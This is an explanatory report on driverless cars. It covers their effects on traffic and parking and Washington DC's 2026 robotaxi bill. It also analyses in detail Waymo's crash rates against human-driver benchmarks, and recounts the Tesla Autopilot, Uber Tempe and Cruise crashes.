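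The 60% figure is a poor forecast for a whole city. The researchers invited 862 households and recruited 50, and two-thirds of the participants were looking forward to driverless cars. About a third said they had moved activities into the chauffeur week. Leaving out trips of more than 25 miles cuts the increase to 47%. On the other hand, 70% said they would have used a real driverless car more, often because they felt awkward about having a stranger at the wheel. The experiment also put too few cars on the road to slow traffic. If everyone sent their car home empty at nine in the morning, traffic jams would discourage some people from doing it.

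A robotaxi passenger pays for each trip, so we can learn little about Waymo from these results. They are more relevant to Tesla's plan to sell self-driving cars.

### Shared cars and parking

Supporters reply that people who can summon a car will not need to own one, and that cities could put parking spaces to better use. In 2015 the International Transport Forum modelled Lisbon with shared self-driving cars in place of private cars and buses. If strangers shared rides and the metro kept running, the city needed only about a tenth as many cars. Total car travel still rose by 6%, and it rose by 89% without shared rides or a metro.

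*Dynamic ride-sharing and fleet sizing for a system of shared autonomous vehicles*, a model of Austin, similarly found that miles driven would rise by more than 8% if strangers did not share rides, and might fall if they did. A 2026 review by Naz and Mattingly combined about 25 studies and found an average increase of around 6%, Streetsblog USA reported. The increase was 5.3% for shared cars, according to the Coalition for Smarter Growth. In its *DC Autonomous Vehicle Study Report*, Washington's transport department found that traffic would grow in every plausible scenario.

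In *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, Riggs objects that most of these forecasts rest on simulations and old travel surveys instead of real operations, which is a fair criticism of their precise percentages. But data from California since then have mostly contradicted the optimistic models, because Waymo's passengers still don't share rides with strangers and its cars still drive more than two-fifths of their miles empty.

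The claim about car ownership may still prove right. One couple in the Sacramento experiment managed with a single car all week and could imagine giving up the other. But the experiment also showed that people can own fewer cars and drive more miles, so a city could gain parking space and still have worse traffic. The National Center for Sustainable Transportation's *Scaling Shared Autonomous Vehicle Services* describes the real-world evidence on how people will adopt these services as limited.

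Robotaxis can also do some jobs that buses do badly. The Phoenix area's public transport agency tested Waymos for six months in a subsidised ride service for older and disabled people (Federal Transit Administration, 2021). Waymo has offered credits for rides to and from stations in San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to The Innovation Majority, a newsletter that supports robotaxis.

### Money and attention

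Hatlestad would rather cities copied Hoboken, New Jersey, and Helsinki. Hoboken has had no traffic deaths since 2017, and Helsinki went a year without one, largely by slowing traffic. Helsinki's result is less likely to be luck, because it has more than ten times as many people as Hoboken, which has about 60,000.

These cities show that ordinary measures can work, but it is much less clear that robotaxis stop other cities from adopting them. The Institute for Progress points out that Washington set out in 2015 to end traffic deaths and has made no lasting progress, even though it has had no commercial robotaxis to divert officials' attention. Drivers who object to losing parking or having to drive more slowly are a more likely obstacle. Of a city's resources, robotaxis mostly use officials' time, and nobody seems to have measured how much of that time they take from other work.

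### A charge per mile, a cap and kerb rules

The District of Columbia Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* combines most of the remedies planners propose. As introduced in May, it would charge robotaxi operators 15 cents a mile, with or without a passenger, to discourage empty driving. After administrative costs, half the money would go to public transport and half to training for ride-hail drivers.

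Waymo's national figures work out at about 20 rides a day for each car. With California's average distances, one car's day in Washington would look like this:

| | Miles | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| With passengers | 72 | $10.80 |
| Empty | 56 | $8.40 |
| Total | 128 | $19.20 |

The mileage charge comes to 96 cents a ride. A fleet of 200 cars would pay about $1.4 million a year, a small fraction of the more than $2 billion the region's transit agency spends running trains and buses. The permit would cost the operator more than the mileage charge. Its fees are $6 million for three years, or about $27 a day for each of 200 cars, whereas a ride-hail company with human drivers pays $5,500 in application fees, according to Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

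The Institute for Progress complains that the charge would apply only to robotaxis, at ten times what an ordinary driver pays per mile in petrol tax. It wants human ride-hail drivers to pay the same rate, which makes sense given how much they also drive without passengers. But Uber and Lyft already pay a 6% tax on their revenue in Washington, or 90 cents on a $15 fare. A robotaxi would pay almost the same per ride as they do if the new charge replaced that tax, and about twice as much if it were added to it. Sidley's lawyers could not tell from the bill which would apply.

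A fee of 15 cents a mile is a weak deterrent to empty cars circling. A car circling downtown at 8 miles an hour would owe $1.20 an hour, less than most garages charge. In *DC Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Needs Stronger Protections for Transit* (2026), Briana James of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for a higher rate on empty miles. Operators would already have to report those miles separately, so the city could easily charge more for them. *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) reports that business groups at the July hearing instead proposed a fee per trip. That would leave empty miles untaxed.

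James and the Institute for Progress favour congestion pricing, which charges drivers for using crowded streets. New York introduced it in January 2025, and *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) links the policy to more use of public transport. Congestion pricing deals with traffic more directly than a flat charge on robotaxis, because it can cover every car and cost more at busy times. Washington's mayor, Muriel Bowser, called it "the wrong policy at the wrong time", according to Streetsblog SF's *Advocates Get D.C. Mayor to Release Buried Report* (2026).

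The bill would cap each operator at 200 cars until the city approved that operator's plans for parking, empty driving and service to all neighbourhoods. A cap limits total traffic more reliably than a charge does. But it can increase the empty miles per ride, because a few cars spread across a city must drive further to reach each passenger. As Waymo's Californian fleet grew, the share of its miles driven to reach pick-ups fell. The Institute for Progress estimates that passengers in Washington would wait more than 30 minutes on average under the cap, and about 15 minutes if two operators had 600 cars each.

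The kerb rules are the least developed part of the bill. Operators would have to explain where their cars will park and name the garages they plan to use. When picking up passengers, the cars would have to "make every effort" not to stop in a traffic lane, but the bill does not set aside any kerb space for them.

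## Do driverless cars crash less than people?

Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers do on city streets in the same areas. The evidence is strong for injuries, still weak for deaths, and missing for freeways. The other American companies do not publish comparable mileage, so outsiders cannot work out reliable crash rates for them.

### Miles and disengagements

In the early years, companies mostly cited the distance their cars had driven. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. Two of the crashes injured someone, and seven were too minor to require an ordinary report to California's DMV. Researchers at Virginia Tech compared this record with human driving and thought Google's cars might have fewer crashes that only damaged property,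 but the cars had not driven far enough to support any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

California also required companies testing there to report "disengagements", when the software gave up control or the safety driver took over. Journalists used the reports to rank the companies. Baidu came first for 2019, with 18,050 miles per disengagement compared with Waymo's 13,219. But Baidu had driven only about 108,000 miles in the state, with six disengagements, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles.

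Companies also decided for themselves which disengagements they had to report. They could improve their score by testing on quiet roads, or by telling safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would have made the tests more dangerous. A car with no safety driver has nobody to take over, so the measure was useless for judging a driverless service.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) made better use of these takeovers by simulating what would have happened if the safety driver had done nothing, then counting the simulated collisions along with the real ones. In 6.1 million miles, a Waymo ran into the back of another vehicle only once, in a simulation where the other driver cut in and immediately braked. Waymo's engineers considered the distance long enough to detect fairly large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but not of serious ones, which were too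 rare.

### How many miles would prove it

Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. In the simplest case, the cars drive the whole distance without a death. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Fn). Cars as dangerous as human drivers could still have a long run without a death by luck. To be 95% confident that luck is not the explanation, the run has to be long enough that such cars would manage it only 5% of the time:

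e^(−Fn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ F = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

According to RAND's 2016 report "Driving to Safety", self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

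If driverless cars had a death rate similar to that of human drivers, researchers would need about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles of driving to measure it to within 20%. If their death rate were 20% lower, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. But 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that they injure people at a lower rate than human drivers do.

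Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars' safety by test-driving them before release, and they were right about deaths. Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure, but it drove most of them while running a paid service. Much of the best evidence that Waymo's cars are safe exists only because they were already operating in several cities.

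In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineering mailing list, a safety researcher objects that nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it. The researcher and several colleagues instead calculated how much crash-free driving adds to the confidence a company already has from design work and testing. This method is more realistic, but outsiders have to trust the company's earlier evidence.

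### Why the formula no longer fits Waymo

The 275-million-mile figure assumes no deaths, but at least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymos by September 2025. One died in San Francisco when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) describes the other death, of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of an empty Waymo in Tempe before another vehicle hit him.

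If any deaths have occurred, the calculation has to use the chance of seeing that many or fewer. For two deaths, the equation becomes e^(−Fn) × (1 + Fn + (Fn)²/2) = 0.05, and the required distance is more than double what it would be with no deaths.

RAND's national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a single fleet. If a fleet's car collides with another car and one person dies, the national rate counts that death against the miles driven by both cars, while the fleet's record counts it against the fleet's miles alone. Driverless Future objected for a different reason, that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, which would raise the target to 291 million miles. But the fairest comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles involved in fatal crashes, which lowers the target.

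*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full version of the IIHS study, provides the figures for such a comparison. In the areas where Waymo operated, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at RAND's national rate | Miles needed at the local rate |
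|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

If Waymo had been in only two fatal crashes by June, it would have needed 286 million miles to show that its fatal crash rate was below the local one, and it had driven slightly less than that. The local rate is only a rough benchmark, partly because it includes lorries and motorcycles. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to publish a separate comparison for deaths. For now, the case that its cars are safer depends on injury data.

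### Waymo's human benchmark

On a web page called the Safety Impact Data Hub, Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. It builds the estimate in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where its cars operate, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars.
2. It counts the vehicles in those crashes, not the crashes themselves. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet with the first number would make it look far more dangerous than it is.
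3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense districts.
4. It raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, nobody reports to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. It includes them whoever was at fault and records the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. The results through June 2026, in crashed vehicles per million miles, were:

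| | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the same method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the human benchmark. The largest difference was at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes. An earlier study of 7.1 million miles had found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the result has held up as the mileage has grown.

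Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies greatly by type of crash. By June 2026, its cars had been in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had been in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and two injury crashes that involved no other vehicle, compared with 72. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

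The percentages for individual cities are less reliable than the overall result. Waymo's injury rate is similar in every city, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, but its estimate of the rate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore reports a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) mainly because it estimates that people crash more in San Francisco.

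### How certain is the 95%?

Waymo's figure for serious injuries is based on only a few crashes. In a June 2026 post, the company reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes through March than expected of human drivers, and its hub put the difference at 47 crashes. If 47 is 94% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 50 such crashes and Waymo had about three.

With so few crashes, luck matters. If Waymo's true average over this distance were below 0.62 crashes, it would have had three or more less than 2.5% of the time. If the average were above 8.77, it would have had three or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. These two numbers are the ends of a 95% confidence interval. Dividing them by the number expected of human drivers gives the range for the reduction:

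| | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rider-only miles | 220.6 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes expected of human drivers | 50 | 58 |
| Waymo's crashes | 3 | 3 |
| Reduction | 94% | 95% |
| 95% confidence interval | 82% to 99% | 85% to 99% |

The calculation treats the human benchmark as exact, although it isn't. But the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the June result to be consistent with no improvement over human drivers.

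The count of three could also rise. Waymo includes a crash in this category only after a police report confirms a serious injury or death, and it marks the case "unknown" until it has the report. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to a federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If that crash is not among the three, adding it would make the reduction 93%, with an interval of 82% to 98%. In July, a crash in Los Angeles left a woman in critical condition, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). That crash could appear only in a later update.

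Crash counts for single cities can be too small to support a conclusion. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two over that distance, but about 15% of the time they would have none.

### Insurance claims

Swiss Re's studies with Waymo used liability claims, the demands for compensation that other people make against a vehicle's insurer. This avoids relying on police reports, which miss some crashes. It also comes closer to measuring fault, because people usually claim against the driver they blame.

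The first study covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers in the same postal areas, and no injury claims. The second study, which found the 92% fall in injury claims, covered 25.3 million miles and also found 88% fewer property damage claims. Waymo had two injury claims over that distance, while human drivers would have had about 26. With so few claims, the 95% interval for the 92% fall is wide, from roughly 72% to 99%.

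Swiss Re's analysts also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic braking and other safety features. The reductions were still 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars.

### The Insurance Institute's count

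Teoh and colleagues at IIHS checked the result without using Waymo's benchmark. They started with 1,692 federal reports on Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024, many of them duplicates, and reduced these to 977 incidents. They kept 736 after removing incidents on private property, cases in which a person was driving, and events that were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car.

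Companies must report even scratches that an ordinary driver would ignore. The three researchers therefore read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. At least two had to agree. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos. Waymo's driverless fleet had driven about 50 million miles.

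| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The overall reduction has a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Austin's result means very little, because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and human drivers would also have had about two crashes over that distance. San Francisco's result is uncertain too, because 25 crashes are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 4% to 58%.

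Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers. The severity of another seven Waymo crashes was unclear from the reports. Even if all seven injured someone and none of the similar crashes by human drivers did, Waymo's rate would still be about 72% lower.

The study's results for cyclists are less reassuring. Waymo's cars were in three crashes with cyclists, about 19% more per mile than human drivers, but the uncertainty range runs from 62% fewer to nearly four times as many. Companies also have to report even very minor contact with cyclists, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison. Over far more miles, Waymo counts nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

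### Why the two sets of figures differ

IIHS found a smaller reduction in crashes than Waymo did, mainly because IIHS counted crashes of every severity, while Waymo emphasises crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is larger in serious crashes, so including many minor ones makes the overall reduction smaller.

The human benchmarks also cover different places. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and many suburbs, although Waymo operated mostly in the city itself during those years. IIHS put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is higher, at 6.71, because it covers the streets where its cars drive and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Without that estimate it would be about 4.6, so most of the gap comes from location. Waymo's benchmark suits its own cars better, since crashes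 are more common in a dense city centre, but it depends on more modelling.

For injuries, the two overall reductions are almost identical, at 81% and 82%, partly by coincidence. Waymo's injury rate on its hub is about 2.4 times the rate IIHS calculated, because it includes injuries too slight for a police report. Waymo's human benchmark is also about 2.5 times the IIHS benchmark, so the differences nearly cancel out.

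Even on the figures from Waymo and IIHS that are least favourable to Waymo, its cars would have 53% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The rates on Waymo's hub imply about 175 injury crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through June 2026. At IIHS's lower human rates, with no allowance for unreported crashes, people would have had about 373 over the same distance.

### Unreported crashes and the choice of roads

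Critics can reasonably question Waymo's correction for crashes that people do not report, because the 32% estimate is national and the true figure may vary by city. Removing the correction lowers Waymo's overall injury reduction from 82% to about 74%. The airbag figures, which have no correction, also show an 82% reduction.

The choice of roads is a more serious limitation. Both comparisons leave out freeways, which California barred Waymo from using in November. They also leave out snow, because Waymo's established cities get very little. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. This probably makes Waymo look worse if its cars do more of their driving at night than people do. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

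Driving on slower roads may make Waymo's safety record look better. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. IIHS had no mileage for each speed limit, so it could not compare crash rates on roads with the same limit. Some of the human crashes happened on fast suburban roads that Waymo rarely used, which could explain part of the difference in injuries. However, Waymo's own benchmark gives less weight to such areas and still shows a large reduction.

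### A better class of driver

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That average is the right comparison for a city that wants to know what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. Someone who never drinks and drives may want to know whether a Waymo is safer than they are. Teoh and colleagues accept that comparing Waymo with how well people could drive is also a legitimate question.

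Researchers cannot directly compare driverless cars with sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles such people drive. But a rough comparison is possible using federal figures cited by Kalra and Paddock, in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If these factors never overlap and explain the same share of serious injuries, removing that 53.5% would reduce the 58 crashes expected of human drivers to 27. Waymo's three crashes would still be 89% fewer, with an interval of about 68% to 98%.

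### Fault

Waymo's figures include every crash in which another vehicle hits one of its cars, so they don't show who was at fault. The evidence suggests that other people cause most of the crashes. Teoh and colleagues thought the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in ten of the 64 driverless crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did.

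In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found a similar pattern across every company that files federal reports. In two-car rear-end crashes between human drivers, the ratio of striking to struck cars is one, because each crash has one of each. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio for driverless cars was 0.12. Without Waymo's crashes it was 0.14, but so few crashes remained that the true figure could be as high as 0.45.

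A car that brakes abruptly can cause another driver to hit it, but a count of who struck whom would not show this. If Waymo's cars often braked this way, other drivers should rear-end them more often per mile than they rear-end human-driven cars. In the IIHS study, they rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Researchers judge fault using descriptions supplied by the companies, so their findings should be treated with caution. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and checked the results against the separate record of which parts of the vehicles touched. Of the 26 crashes in which that record showed the driverless car hitting the other vehicle, the model identified only seven. The companies' wording seems to have caused the errors. Jang therefore used the contact record for the rear-end result, but the IIHS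 judgements about blame are based on people reading the same kind of description.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match police data. That is reasonable for counting, but it can miss crashes between other vehicles that a badly placed robotaxi contributed to. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which draws on 78 of the company's more serious crash reports, describes one crash in which an SUV driver tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck. The truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison would exclude this crash because it happened on a freeway, and also because of the contact rule if neither vehicle touched the Waymo.

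### Empty cars

Koopman's point that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to hurt applies to a large share of Waymo's crashes. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless cars that crashed were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the Waymo had passengers. Jang estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone.

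This accounts for only part of Waymo's lower injury rate, because its cars also crash less often. If all 64 had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones did, there would have been about 29 injury crashes, counting those of unknown severity. Waymo's rate would still be about 66% below the human rate counted the same way. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's airbag figures show as large an improvement as its injury figures.

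### Who did the counting

Waymo employees wrote most of the company's published research, and Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the insurance studies. IIHS is independent of the company, but Teoh and Kidd worked with Waymo's scientists on a checklist for this kind of research. All the studies rely on Waymo for mileage data.

A large error would be hard for Waymo to hide because outsiders can repeat its calculation. The company publishes the federal report number of each crash it counts and its mileage for small areas of each city. If its cars were no safer than human drivers, Waymo would have to report more than three times the miles it had driven to produce the 68% reduction that IIHS found.

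California's trip records make it very unlikely that Waymo has overstated its mileage. Abdelhalim's analysis of those records found 86 million miles between August 2023 and December 2025. Waymo's hub listed 91.4 million miles in the state through December 2025, including driving before August 2023. Waymo supplied both sets of figures, but it would face penalties for misleading the regulator.

The totals also combine many versions of Waymo's software, so a recent decline in safety could be hard to see. Subtracting the March figures from the June ones gives about 27 injury crashes in the latest 50.7 million miles, 83% fewer than the roughly 161 human drivers would have had. That is slightly better than the long-term average. Waymo may have revised some older figures between the two updates, so this is only a rough check.

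### Companies that publish less

Waymo's record cannot show whether other driverless cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), an early study of driving in San Francisco, found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human Uber drivers, while Cruise's crashed much more often. The study covered only about 750,000 miles driven by Cruise, and its crash count included minor contacts.

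The IIHS data suggest the same thing. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars. Cruise said in autumn 2023 that it had driven about 5 million driverless miles, which would mean roughly eight crashes per million miles. That is more than three times the human rate for the San Francisco region, where most of the crashes happened. The comparison is too harsh because Cruise concentrated on the dense city centre, but it gives no sign that Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers.

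Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in the third quarter of 2025, against a national average of one every 702,000 miles. The comparison favors Autopilot because drivers use it mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and because Teslas are newer than the average car. Tesla also mainly counts crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, while the national figure includes many milder ones. Because a person was supervising Autopilot throughout, Tesla's figure doesn't show how often the cars would crash without a driver.

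Tesla's total of "autonomous" robotaxi miles may include supervised driving. The company reports its robotaxis' crashes to NHTSA, but through 2025 it had the agency withhold the crash descriptions as confidential. California collects mileage from companies that carry passengers in driverless cars there, but most of Tesla's robotaxis are in other states.

A new company could provide useful evidence without driving hundreds of millions of miles. RAND's formula gives the distance a company would have to drive without a particular kind of crash to show that its cars have a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers in the cities IIHS studied. The serious-injury rate comes from Waymo's benchmark.

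| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 4.06 | 0.7 million |
| Injury | 1.49 | 2 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Fatal | 0.022 | 136 million |

Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than a million miles unsupervised by September. If Tesla published that mileage by city, with a full description of each crash, outsiders could already roughly estimate how often the robotaxis crash. They would probably need several million more miles to estimate how often people are injured.

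### The data that would settle it

In July 2026, IIHS published its results for crashes through the end of 2024. By publication, Waymo had driven more than five times as far as the study covered. Teoh and colleagues attribute the delay to cleaning up NHTSA's data and reading hundreds of crash descriptions, a slow process they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

They want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and place, separating driverless miles from supervised ones. They also want the agency to:

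- mark one complete report for each crash
- use the same injury scale as the police
- record the type of crash and the damage in standard categories
- stop companies from withholding whole descriptions
- distinguish remote assistance from a person steering the car remotely

Since June 2025, NHTSA's damage threshold for crash reports has been closer to the one for ordinary drivers. This removes many trivial incidents but makes newer crash totals hard to compare with older ones.

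Even the simpler fields can mislead. Jang found 791 crashes in which a tow truck took away only the driverless car, and 159 in which one took the other vehicle. Companies often tow a car after a light knock because it cannot resume driving itself, so towing does not reliably indicate a severe crash. For driverless operation, Waymo reported no operator while Cruise listed a remote one, so a researcher who searches only for cars with no operator will miss every Cruise crash.

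Researchers could compare robotaxis with human drivers more precisely if states reported exact coordinates for every crash, which California often fails to do, and estimated traffic by hour and speed limit. They could then compare a robotaxi on a 25-mile-an-hour street at midnight with people driving on the same street at the same hour. They will also need data from many more driverless miles to compare deaths and freeway crashes.

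## Crashes and breakdowns that changed the argument

Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on average, but regulators have often responded more to single events than to averages. One crash in 2023 led to the end of Cruise's robotaxi service. In November 2026 California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways after incidents in which nobody was hurt. Supporters say regulators give rare failures too much weight, while critics say a rare failure can expose a danger that doesn't show up in an average.

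### The Autopilot death in Florida, 2016

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was using Autopilot in his Tesla on a highway near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across his path. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed him. Brown had set the speed at 74 mph and had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, according to EHS Today (2017). Neither he nor the car braked. *Investigation PE 16-007*, which Habib wrote for NHTSA, recorded that the car's separate emergency braking system gave no warning.

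The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too much on the automation. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, also criticised Tesla's design for letting him stop paying attention for long periods. NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. It cited a fall of almost 40% in crashes after Tesla installed Autopilot's steering feature, but outside analysts later found that most of the cars lacked the mileage data needed to calculate that figure.

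In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver was killed, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Tesla had updated Autopilot several times since Brown's death, so a company that can update its fleet will not necessarily fix a known weakness. Both crashes involved driver-assistance systems supervised by a person, so they are weak evidence about driverless cars.

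### Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, 2018

Elaine Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die after a self-driving car hit her. On the night of March 18, 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car struck her at 39 mph. It was a Volvo running Uber's software, with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's log:

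| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
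| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. When the car was 243 feet away, 3.9 seconds before impact, it could have stopped in about 140 feet within Uber's own braking limits.

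The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the safety driver during the delay. After the delay, if the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the car would only slow gently and sound an alarm.

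Hard braking could still have slowed the car to roughly 20 mph before it hit Herzberg, a speed that most pedestrians survive. This assumes that the car started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, that the brakes took a third of a second to respond, and that the car then slowed at 0.92 g, the average police found it could achieve on that road. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, that system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations.

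The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for removing the second employee from its test cars and rarely checking whether the remaining one was paying attention. It listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

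Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also re-enabled Volvo's braking system and put a second employee back in each car. None of these changes required new technology, so the crash is better evidence about Uber's management than about what self-driving software could do in 2018. All of Uber's Volvos of that model ran the same software, so any of them could have made the same mistake. Nobody can tell from the log whether another company's software has a similar flaw.

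### Cruise's crash and what it told regulators, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked but hit her too, then stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly detected a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The human driver fled.

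A human driver might also have hit the woman. But engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that an attentive driver would have known about the collision and would not have kept driving and dragged her.

Cruise representatives met officials from California's DMV the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended before the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that its staff had meant to show the full video and that internet problems may have interrupted it. They also found that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud, though more than 100 employees already knew about it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators.

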